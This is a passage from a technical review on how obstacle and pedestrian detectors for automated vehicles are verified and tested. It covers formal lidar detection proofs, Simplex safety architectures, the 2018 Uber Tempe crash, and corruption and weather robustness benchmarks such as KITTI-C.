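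A network can be trained on examples without the missing rules, but the examples are not a specification. A requirement such as "report every solid object taller than 50 cm within 40 m" covers infinitely many scenes, but a training set contains only finitely many labelled images. Salay and Czarnecki add that these images are not guaranteed to be representative. Dangerous situations are rare on the road and so tend to be rare in the data, and road conditions may drift away from those in the data over time. Good performance on the training images also does not verify the network, because training adjusts the weights to produce that performance.

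To estimate the practical impact, they judged which of the software verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends remain applicable. They gave methods that the standard highly recommends twice the weight of those it only recommends.

| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
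| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-detecting network usually lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, and the comparison does not cover that combination. The percentages also measure the share of listed methods, weighted by recommendation, not how much each method contributes to safety. They do show that both gaps contribute to the difficulty. Making networks easier to interpret would make many verification methods usable again, but developers would still have no specification to verify the network against.

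Another approach is to specify the car's behaviour instead of the detector's. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggest requiring that the vehicle keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This requirement is precise and mentions neither pedestrians nor neural networks. It makes the problem smaller, but someone still has to define "any object" by specifying which things a car may drive through. Exhaust gas, wheel spray and a drifting plastic bag can all appear in sensor data, and a car that kept its distance from all of them would brake constantly.

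### Conditions that nobody can list

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. It requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and an exact statement of the property. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can build the environment model for a car in rush-hour traffic. They argue that it may be impossible even to define all the environment's variables precisely, let alone all its possible behaviours.

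Suppose an engineer chooses 12 factors: fog density, rain rate, drop size, height of the sun, direction of the sun, oncoming headlights, dirt on the lens, wetness of the road, the pedestrian's distance, posture and clothing, and the number of other radars in view. With five levels for each factor, there are $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, combinations. Simulating each for ten seconds in real time would take 77 years on one computer, but only about a month on a thousand.

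Overlooking a factor is a bigger problem than the number of combinations, even though each added factor multiplies that number by five. The lidars in Darmstadt lost their target boards in thin fog, possibly because of drifting patches of denser fog or moisture on the sensor covers. The weather station recorded neither, so a simulation based on its data would be unlikely to reproduce the loss.

Verifiers often model an uncertain environment as free to do anything within broad limits. This works well for a computer chip with a fixed set of inputs. In traffic, this approach lets another car swerve across the road at the last moment in every scenario, so the verifier reports collisions that no design could prevent. Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these spurious failures that the result would be useless.

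One alternative is to start from the guarantee that the car will keep its distance. The designer works out which assumptions about the surroundings are sufficient for that guarantee, and the car checks while driving that they still hold. The list of assumptions is finite because it contains only what the proof uses. By 2017 the approach had worked only in simple cases. It also depends on the car detecting when an assumption fails, and fog or dirt may impair the sensors it needs for this.

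### Known weights, unpredictable responses

Developers can inspect every weight in a network and calculate its exact output for any image by running the network on it, but they lack a shorter description that also covers images they haven't run.

Obstacle recognition has no complete analytic model because a network's simple parts can combine in too many ways to analyse each one. Many networks are built from units that output either zero (off) or a weighted sum of their inputs (on). While the same units stay on, the whole network is equivalent to one linear formula, which is easy to analyse, but a different image may switch on different units and so change the formula. A network with only 100 such units has up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, on-off patterns, and detectors have far more than 100 units.

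Some other kinds of learned model are easier to read than neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which might forecast the weather using intermediate quantities labelled "temperature" and "precipitation type". If a pedestrian classifier were as readable, reviewers could spot faulty reasoning even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. They cannot review a neural network's weights in this way.

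Proofs about networks are still possible for small networks or narrow ranges of input. Bansal and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so with every known method the computing time grows explosively in the worst case. An engineer can avoid this difficulty by not using a network for the part of the task that most needs a guarantee.

### A lidar detector with a proof

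Bansal and colleagues let the network control ordinary driving and ask what a separate, simpler detector would have to determine to prevent collisions.

Their answer leaves out most of what a modern detector reports, including the class. Let $O_i$ be the area that obstacle $i$ occupies and $X$ the whole area in which the car can move. The function $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the car's position $x$ lies inside the set named in its subscript and 0 otherwise. Then

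$$\prod_i \mathbf{1}_{X\setminus O_i}(x) = \mathbf{1}_{X\setminus \bigcup_i O_i}(x)$$

The left side equals 1 if the car is outside every obstacle, and the right side equals 1 if it is outside the total area they occupy. The two are always equal, so a car that can detect the occupied area doesn't need to distinguish between the obstacles. But obstacles move, so the car must also predict where they could be by the time it has stopped. If it cannot measure their speed reliably, Bansal and colleagues have it assume a high speed, which is safe but makes the car more cautious.

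Height matters only if the object might be high enough to drive under. If the detector places an obstacle too close, the car brakes early, but if it places the obstacle too far away, the car may hit it. The evaluation therefore accepts any underestimate of distance but limits overestimates to 10 cm plus 5 per cent of the true distance. The detector must also cover at least 75 per cent of the line that the obstacle blocks on the road.

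The detector itself is an existing program called Depth Clustering, which contains no neural network. Its crucial step is to separate obstacles from the road. It takes the lidar points in one vertical column, starting with the lowest, and calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next:

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the vertical and $\Delta x$ the horizontal distance between the two points. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. When the slope changes by more than a threshold of 10°, the program marks the point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

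If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the line from the last point on the road to the lower hit has some slope $\alpha$, and the line between the two hits has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes by $\alpha$ and then by $90° - \alpha$. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, far above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the program detects it exactly when $\alpha$ is greater than 10°.

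An engineer can calculate which case applies from the lidar's height and beam angles. A beam pointing down at an angle $\xi$ from a sensor at height $H_L$ is at height $H_L - D\tan\xi$ after travelling a horizontal distance $D$. At 50 m, beams 0.2° apart are about 17 cm apart in height. The lowest beam that clears the road hits an upright surface no more than 17 cm up, and the next one no more than 35 cm up, so the program must detect any upright object at least 35 cm tall. A box 20 cm tall may be hit by only one beam, and detection then depends on where the previous beam met the road.

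Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, objects with a gap beneath them and changes in the gradient of the road. They also allow for sensor noise. If the error in each distance has a known limit, such as 2 cm, they can calculate limits on the slopes. For the roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset, they calculated the minimum detectable height for upright surfaces, surfaces inclined at 60° and objects with a gap of 27 cm beneath them. This height stayed below 0.5 m in all three cases out to the lidar's range of 75 m.

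The guarantee depends on three conditions. For every beam that meets a solid surface within range, the lidar must record an echo from the first thing the beam hits. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 18 cm at 75 m for this lidar. At least one beam must also land on the road in front of the obstacle, so other sensors have to cover the first 6.7 m, where the roof lidar cannot.

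The practical test used 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the Waymo dataset. They contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, with each obstacle counted again in every frame. An automatic comparison accepted the detections of 7,402 and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The team inspected these by hand and found that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or offset from it, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two boxes.

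This is good evidence that the geometry works on real data, but the result of zero misses depends on the team's review of its own detector. Before the review, the rate was 97.8 per cent. The frames are also not independent, since the ten split boxes all belonged to the same vehicle in consecutive frames. More importantly, the test did not count false positives, so a detector that marked the whole road as blocked would also have had zero misses.

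### From a proof to a speed limit

A guaranteed detection distance determines a safe speed. With the 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² deceleration used earlier, a car that is certain to detect an obstacle at 75 m can stop for it from about 98 km/h on a dry road. At 4 m/s² on a wet road, the limit is about 81 km/h. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a neural network, because there is no known distance at which it is certain to detect a pedestrian.

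*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes how a car can use the proof. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a neural network drives and the lidar program runs beside it. If the program finds an obstacle the network missed, it overrides the network and stops the car. The program can establish that an obstacle exists but not what it is, and it can respond only with a full stop, which can make the car overcautious.

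*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same division to the sensors. Only the learned controller receives camera images, while the safe controller relies on lidar, because software can process lidar data without any learned component. The safe controller reduces the point cloud to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45° to each side, which are easy to analyse but give a very coarse picture of a street.

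Aircraft designers have also adopted the method. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the lidar geometry to check whether a landing site is clear, on the grounds that deep-learning detectors did not yet meet certification requirements. An obstacle on the landing target itself would complicate the check, because the program would normally treat that spot as ground.

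### Checks that need no definition of a pedestrian

Even without a full specification of recognition, engineers can state precisely some things that a correct detector must never do. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces spatio-temporal perception logic, a formal language for writing such rules. It can express relations between bounding boxes in space and over time, and a program searches recorded detector output for violations of these rules.

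A detector can be required to assign a class to each new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. Other rules require every 3D box to contain at least one lidar point and forbid objects from jumping from place to place between frames. These checks don't require human labels. In a sequence from the public dataset KITTI, the detector SqueezeDet labelled the same person a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next. At least one of those labels must be wrong, and a program can detect the error without identifying which label is wrong. An engineer can relax a rule that is too strict, for example by requiring the correct class in four frames out of five, but checking that rule does require labels.

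Checking arbitrary formulas can take an impractical amount of computing time, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted version that a computer can check efficiently on recordings. A deeper limitation is that a detector can be consistent and still be wrong. A detector that labels every pedestrian a car in every frame never breaks the rule against changing class, and one that misses a pedestrian altogether produces no box to check.

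Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, specify a different part of the task, the position of the box. They call a detection safe if the predicted box completely contains the labelled box. Intersection over union, the usual measure, can score an unsafe box higher than a safe one. A predicted box that cuts off a fifth of a pedestrian's labelled box but is otherwise exact scores 0.8, although a car that relies on its edge could hit the part left out. A predicted box that contains the whole labelled box but is twice as wide scores 0.5, although a car that stays outside it will not hit the pedestrian.

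A simple repair based on this definition is to enlarge the predicted boxes. Cheng and colleagues compare these boxes with the labels in the training data to find the enlargement that would make every box cover its pedestrian. In their example, the factors are 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height. The software then applies them to every box while the car is driving.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to prove, with a program that checks logical deductions, that the enlarged boxes would always cover the pedestrian on the road. The proof failed at first because nobody had stated that the labels themselves must contain the whole pedestrian. It succeeded once they added this premise and a simple rule about containment. But it also assumes that whatever holds for the detector on the training data holds throughout the operational design domain, which they call an extremely strong assumption. Fog that was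 missing from the training data could make that assumption false. The proof is still useful because it shows exactly which claim needs evidence.

### Detected for 5.6 seconds and never recognised

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how a system can detect a person and still fail to respond. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 that was driving itself under the supervision of an operator, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting, and the system reported no sensor faults. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had made of her:

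| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
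| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected her when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Under the assumptions used earlier, a car can stop from that speed in about 43 m. The system tracked her until the impact, but each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her previous positions to predict her path. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. As a result, its predictions never reflected her steady movement across the road for long enough to affect the outcome.

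When the software detected an emergency 1.2 s before impact, it held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had designed in case of a false alarm. By then it could no longer avoid the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the circumstances of the crash, so unstable classification was one cause among several.

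Bansal and colleagues list the crash among cases in which a system failed to detect that an obstacle existed, but the investigators' timeline does not support this description. The sensors had detected something at the woman's position, and the software lost the information about where it was going. A separate detector that ignored class might still have helped, because it would not have discarded her earlier positions when her assigned class changed. But she was outside the car's lane until about 1.5 s before impact. To brake earlier, the car would have needed either a correct prediction or a rule to brake for anyone who could step into its lane. With such a rule, it would make little progress in a city.

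The crash also shows how difficult it is to list the conditions on the road, though the missing condition was familiar. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Yet Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they occasionally met people crossing between junctions.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes. Engineers can state and test this requirement exactly without defining a pedestrian. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed.

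### Where analysis stops

Engineers can establish quite a lot about obstacle detection by analysis without defining a pedestrian. In clear air, they can show that a lidar will separate a solid object of a given size from the road, allow for a known amount of sensor noise, and calculate a safe speed from the result. They can also define consistent tracking and when a bounding box is large enough.

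The guarantee is weaker in bad weather, because fog breaks the condition that every solid surface within range returns an echo. If the fog is uniform and its density is known, the lidar equation gives the reduced range, which partly restores the guarantee. The 48 m range in the earlier example would still let a car stop from about 76 km/h on a dry road. But a dark coat reflects less than most surfaces, the fog may be thicker along some beams than others, and the fog itself can produce the first echo. Bansal and colleagues leave detection in such weather to future research.

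Spray causes the opposite problem. A dense plume behind a lorry can produce points that rise steeply from the road, and the geometric program will mark them as an obstacle. The proof remains valid, because it guarantees only that the program will not miss solid objects, but the car may stop on a motorway for a cloud of water. Engineers could add a filter that removes spray, but it would have to distinguish water from a pedestrian seen through it. If it removed the pedestrian's points as well, the proof would no longer guarantee that the program detects the pedestrian. Deciding what the car can safely ignore is the part of the task that still depends on recognition.

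## How performance under degraded conditions is measured

Nobody can calculate how a network will respond to fog or spray, so developers have to test it. They get test data either by using software to add corruptions to clean recordings or by recording sensor data while driving through real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

Simulated corruption is cheap and easy to control. A network can be tested on the same street with and without simulated fog, so any drop in its score must come from that fog. The labels from the clean recording also remain valid, even for a pedestrian whom the fog hides completely. Simulation can also produce an almost unlimited amount of data. One lidar benchmark described in a 2024 survey by Song and colleagues applies 25 corruptions at six levels each to 7,481 scenes, which gives more than 1.1 million examples.

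Real recordings include effects that nobody thought of simulating. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues list three datasets of such recordings: Seeing Through Fog, Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions and Ithaca365. They point out that these datasets are usually small, since bad weather is rare and expensive to record. The datasets also come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training sets, so a detector may score worse because of these differences rather than the weather. Annotators cannot label a pedestrian who is invisible in the recording, so the test doesn't count that pedestrian as missed.

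A fog chamber exposes sensors to real droplets under controlled conditions. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a dataset with about 12,000 samples, plus 1,500 from such a chamber.

### KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C

In 2023 Dong and colleagues released three synthetic benchmarks that many later papers use. They took the validation recordings of three public driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, and corrupted them in up to 27 ways:

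| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | 10 | Missing lidar points, interference from other lidars, pixel noise |
| Motion | 3 | Motion blur, fast-moving objects, errors in correcting lidar points for the car's own movement |
| Object | 8 | Points missing from a single object, objects stretched or rotated |
| Alignment | 2 | Camera and lidar out of line or out of step |

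Each of the 27 corruption types has five severity levels, which gives 135 variants. KITTI-C omits three types because the underlying dataset lacks the necessary information. The list is broad, but it doesn't include mud or water drops on a camera lens, and it doesn't cover radar. Some of the corruptions stretch or rotate objects, which tests the detector on unusual shapes rather than on degraded sensor data.

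The weather corruptions for lidar come from physical models like the fog simulation described earlier, while those for cameras are image effects designed to look realistic. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* that the severity levels have no physical units. A developer whose operational design domain includes fog with 100 m visibility therefore can't tell which level matches those conditions.

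If $\text{AP}_{c,s}$ is a detector's average precision under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $C$ is the set of corruptions tested, the benchmark score is the mean

$$\text{AP}_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{AP}_{c,s}$$

and the relative loss is

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of its clean-data score that a detector loses under corruption. The lidar detector SECOND, for example, scores 81.59 for cars on clean KITTI data and 70.45 on average under corruption, so its RCE is (81.59 − 70.45)/81.59, or 13.65 per cent.

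The average loss for a lidar detector covers 19 corruptions, since the camera corruptions don't apply. Only four of the 19 are weather conditions. SECOND loses 9 per cent in simulated fog but 36 per cent in simulated snow. Milder corruptions, such as small random errors in the points, lower the average loss, so adding a few more of them would make every detector look more robust.

Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors, 11 on KITTI-C, ten on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C. These are some of their results, which are now mainly of historical interest:

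| Detector | Sensors | Benchmark | Clean | Corrupted | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Lidar | KITTI-C | 81.59 | 70.45 | 13.7% |
| 3DSSD | Lidar | KITTI-C | 80.03 | 60.55 | 24.3% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | nuScenes-C | 59.28 | 49.81 | 16.0% |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | nuScenes-C | 41.65 | 22.79 | 45.3% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | nuScenes-C | 68.45 | 61.03 | 10.8% |

Detectors that scored higher on clean data generally scored higher on corrupted data too. The effect of weather, however, differed between the two benchmarks. Simulated snow lowered every detector's score on KITTI-C by more than 35 per cent, but it lowered CenterPoint's score on nuScenes-C by only 6 per cent. Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes prepares detectors for bad weather because its training data contains rain. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEVFormer, a camera detector trained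 on the same dataset, lost 86 per cent of its score in snow. The scoring rules may also contribute. KITTI requires an intersection over union of at least 0.7 for a car, whereas nuScenes compares only the centres of the boxes, so a box of the wrong size can still count as correct.

### The best scores in 2026

Two camera-lidar detectors published in 2026 have smaller reported losses on nuScenes-C than BEVFusion had in 2023. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a score of 68.5 under corruption and 74.9 on clean data, a loss of 8.55 per cent. RoboDistill (Song and colleagues, 2026) averages 65.5 under corruption and 70.52 on clean data, a loss of about 7 per cent. The averages are not directly comparable, because *MambaFusion* covers 20 corruption types and RoboDistill's results cover all 27.

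RoboDistill scores 86.81 for cars in simulated rain on KITTI-C, compared with 52.55 for the best detector of 2023. To prepare the part of the network that processes images, its developers corrupted driving images with the benchmark's own corruption types and trained that part to reconstruct the clean versions. Without this step, the score in rain was 56.76. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on the kinds of corruption in the test, so the score is little evidence of how well RoboDistill would handle a kind that its developers did not anticipate.

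Networks are usually trained on clean data only. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), for example, trains on clean nuScenes recordings and tests on corruptions absent from the training data. A score means little unless it is clear whether the training data also included corrupted recordings.

Scores also depend on how the corrupted test data is combined. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) mixes six corruption types in one test set instead of averaging separate tests. On KITTI cars at the same difficulty level, the standard SECOND detector scores 62.17 on this mixed set, about eight points below its KITTI-C average.

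### Trained in clear daylight, tested in bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used images of real weather, with no simulated corruption. They trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. Without further training, they then tested the detectors on 490 fog, 1,661 rain, 496 snow and 487 night images from another dataset, ACDC. A detection counted as correct if its class was right and its box had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the labelled box.

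Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds and classifies objects in one pass. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, proposing regions that may contain an object and then classifying them. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the image to one another. The retention score is the average mAP in the four bad conditions divided by the mAP in clear weather:

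| Detector | mAP, clear | mAP, bad conditions | Retention | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.22 | 43.73 | 0.73 | 16.49 |
| YOLOv8m | 66.98 | 50.10 | 0.75 | 16.88 |
| YOLO11m | 68.18 | 50.94 | 0.75 | 17.24 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.94 | 44.98 | 0.80 | 10.96 |
| DETR | 27.95 | 19.17 | 0.69 | 8.78 |

Which detector is the most robust depends on the measure. Faster R-CNN retains the largest share of its clear-weather score. DETR loses the fewest points, but only because its score is low to begin with. YOLO11m has the highest score in bad conditions, which is what matters for pedestrian safety. DETR's result is also weak evidence about transformers in general, because its score of 28 in clear weather suggests that the training settings, which were largely the same for all five detectors, did not suit it.

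Night was by far the worst condition, with losses of 50 to 63 per cent. Rain cost between 19 and 35 per cent, snow between 16 and 24 per cent, and fog no more than 3 per cent. The losses also varied greatly by class, as the figures for YOLO11m show:

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Labelled objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% | 57 |
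| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% | 22 |
| Person | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 829 |

The good results for cars probably owe more to the training images, which contained 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses, than to cars' size and distinctive structure. Mahin and colleagues credit the latter, but buses and trucks are larger. The performance losses for trucks and buses are also very uncertain because the night images contained just 22 trucks and 57 buses. The figures for people are more reliable, but they are poor even in clear weather. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of the labelled people in clear daylight and 36 per cent at night.

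The study is meant to isolate the effect of weather, but it also changes the dataset. Also testing the detectors on clear daytime images from ACDC would have shown how much of the performance loss came from the change of dataset.

The tiny loss in fog is especially doubtful. The average gives each class equal weight, so 23 buses count as much as 2,134 cars, and YOLO11m happened to do better on those buses than on buses in clear weather. Annotators may also have left out objects that the fog hid. But in the simulations by Vassilev and colleagues, fog was among the most damaging conditions. The two results could both be right, because the fog may have differed in density. Neither study states how far a person could have seen in it.

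### Do simulated tests predict real ones?

Dong and colleagues report that detectors behaved consistently in their simulated weather and in real bad weather, although they accept that a gap remains between the two. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied how synthetic and real corruptions compare in semantic segmentation, a related task in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Using models trained on clear images of city streets, they compared scores under 15 synthetic corruptions with scores on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night.

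The Pearson correlation measured agreement between the real and synthetic scores. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the synthetic ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
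| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones overall, but not for every condition. The overall figure may overstate this reliability. If some models are better in general, they will tend to score higher on both the synthetic and real-world tests, even if the synthetic corruptions don't resemble real road conditions.

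The weak results for fog and night have plausible causes. The standard fog effect lays a pattern over the image without using the distance to each object, so it can obscure a nearby car as much as a distant one. The standard brightness effect makes images lighter, so it was unlikely to predict performance in the dark. Better simulations might predict performance more accurately, and the lidar simulations in KITTI-C do use distance. But the Darmstadt measurements showed that a model that suits one lidar may not suit another.

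Even a perfect correlation between scores on synthetic and real tests would not show how large the real loss will be. Every model could lose 10 points in simulated fog and 40 in real fog, and the two sets of scores would still be perfectly correlated. Synthetic tests are therefore more useful for choosing between detectors than for deciding whether one is good enough to drive with.

Developers can check whether simulated weather looks realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the middle 80 per cent of the range in real photographs. According to its description, this check does not establish that models would rank the same in real weather.

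The driving simulator CARLA, which Vassilev and colleagues used, has similar weaknesses. Its images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are simplified, and its cameras produce clear images at speeds where a real camera's images would blur. The team therefore also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the average confidence of the five detectors was still about zero when the car reached its stopping distance of about 19 m from the sign. This matches the late detections in the simulation, but two reported runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen in traffic.

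### Why a good average can hide a dangerous detector

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, of whom five are in the car's path and close enough to require braking. Detector A finds the other 95 but misses those five, so a car relying on it would hit them. Detector B misses only ten people, all on distant pavements. If both report equally few false positives, detector A has the higher average precision (AP).

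In a test set with equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, a distant parked car counts as much towards the mean over classes as a pedestrian straight ahead. With unequal numbers, each object in the rarer class counts for more. In the night images that Mahin and colleagues used, missing one truck reduces average recall over the classes as much as missing 38 people. The main table for KITTI-C gives results only for cars.

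Confidence scores can also seem reliable when a detector misses many objects. Mahin and colleagues measured the gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that were correct. For YOLO11m, the average gap was only 2.1 percentage points in clear weather and 1.4 points at night. But this measure includes only objects the detector reported, and at night it missed nearly two thirds of the labelled people.

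### Ten misses in a row

Two detectors can have the same average precision (AP) and the same 10 per cent miss rate but pose different risks, depending on how their misses are spread over time. Missing a pedestrian in every tenth frame does little harm because the tracker bridges the gaps, but missing the same pedestrian for a whole second can cause a crash.

If each miss were independent of the others, like the roll of a die, the probability of ten successive misses at this rate would be

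$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. At ten frames per second, ten misses last about a second, in which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 m. On this calculation, a detector with a mediocre score per frame would almost never lose an obstacle for that long.

The calculation fails in fog, because the fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame is still there in the next. Suppose one encounter in ten takes place in dense fog, where the detector misses 90 per cent of frames, and it misses only 1 per cent in the other encounters. The overall miss rate is still about 10 per cent. But the probability of ten successive misses is now

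$$0.1 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.01^{10} \approx 0.035$$

or about one encounter in 29. Even this assumes that misses within the fog are independent of one another. If the detector either saw or missed the pedestrian throughout each encounter, the figure would be one in ten.

In one simulation by Vassilev and colleagues, a car approached a stop sign with altered colours and texture at 30 mph (48 km/h), in thick fog and under a low sun. The average confidence of the five detectors stayed at around 0.02 from 43.55 m away to the stopping distance of 25.55 m. It reached the required 0.75 only when the car was 11 to 12 m from the sign. At the car's speed, the low confidence over those first 18 m would have lasted about 1.3 s, or 13 frames at ten frames per second.

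### Scores tied to braking

A safety-weighted measure gives most weight to errors that could lead to a collision. The simplest version divides the results by distance. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* reports separate scores on the ONCE driving dataset for objects up to 30 m away, from 30 to 50 m and beyond 50 m. This prevents good results near the car from hiding poor ones farther away, but within the same range it treats a pedestrian in the lane and one behind a fence alike.

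The lidar test by Bansal and colleagues went further by counting only obstacles that posed a risk of collision.

The stop-sign test by Vassilev and colleagues covers a whole approach instead of single frames: confidence must reach the threshold before the stopping distance and stay there. The run in fog met this condition about 14 m too late. The stopping distance assumes a reaction time of roughly one second, during which the car travels more than 13 m, so it would have passed the sign before the brakes took effect. To stop within the remaining 11.5 m on a dry road, the car would have had to approach at no more than about 27 km/h. Engineers can use a result in this form to work out how much to reduce the speed, which they can't do with an AP score.

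Requiring confidence to stay high exposes failures that an average over frames would mostly obscure. In the team's other reported run with a real car, at 10 mph (16 km/h), confidence was above the threshold from about 28 to 12 m. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 m and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. Under the strict rule, the car confirmed the sign only at 7 m, even though confidence was high in most frames.

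Vassilev and colleagues ran 972 combinations of weather and obstruction in their first set of simulations and another 1,056 in a second, harsher set. A large share of these runs passed, but that share does not estimate how often a car would fail on the road, because the team chose the combinations to cover a range of conditions rather than to match how often drivers meet them. The threshold of 0.75 was also chosen for this scenario, and the average over five detectors may differ from the output of the single network in a given car.

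A stop sign is easier to test with than a pedestrian because it does not move. For someone walking towards the road, the evaluator must also decide when the car should begin to brake. A detector can pass a test that starts only when the person enters the lane, even if it detected them too late for the car to stop, but if the test starts while they are still on the pavement, the result depends on a prediction of where they will go.

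## Training networks on degraded data

Training adjusts a network's weights to make its average error over the training examples as small as possible. Let $x_i$ be the sensor data in example $i$, $y_i$ its labels and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows with the difference between the network's output and the labels. Training searches for the weights that minimise

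$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

All $N$ examples have the same weight, so a weather condition affects the result in proportion to its share of the examples. If 1 per cent of the frames are foggy, the average is

$$0.99\,\bar L_{\text{clear}} + 0.01\,\bar L_{\text{fog}}$$

where the bars mark the average loss in each condition. Suppose that the loss is 0.2 in clear frames and 2.0 in foggy ones, which gives a total of 0.218. Halving the loss in fog lowers the total by 0.01, but so does a 5 per cent improvement in clear weather. A large enough network may achieve both, but the formula gives fog no priority. Large driving datasets consist mainly of clear daytime scenes, as Mahin and colleagues point out, so most detectors start from this position.

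Developers can give fog more weight in training by repeating the foggy frames. If foggy frames made up half the examples, halving the loss in fog would lower the total loss by 0.5, more than perfect detection in clear weather could. But a network trained repeatedly on the same few foggy streets may memorise them, so developers need more foggy frames, which they can simulate, generate or record.

### Adding fog and snow to clear lidar scans

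Martin Hahner's group at ETH Zürich developed the fog simulator that many later studies use, in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*. Its input is a real scan from clear weather and a value for the extinction coefficient $\alpha$. For each point at distance $R$, the program does the following:

1. It multiplies the strength of the object's echo by $e^{-2\alpha R}$.
2. It calculates, in steps of 10 cm, where the fog itself would return the strongest echo and how strong that echo would be.
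3. If the fog's echo is stronger, it moves the point to that distance, multiplied by a random factor between a half and two. Otherwise it leaves the point in place with the reduced strength.

Without the random factor, the false points would form a neat circle around the car.

The group trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, with and without simulated fog, and tested them on 786 scenes of real dense fog. The table gives AP at the dataset's moderate difficulty level:

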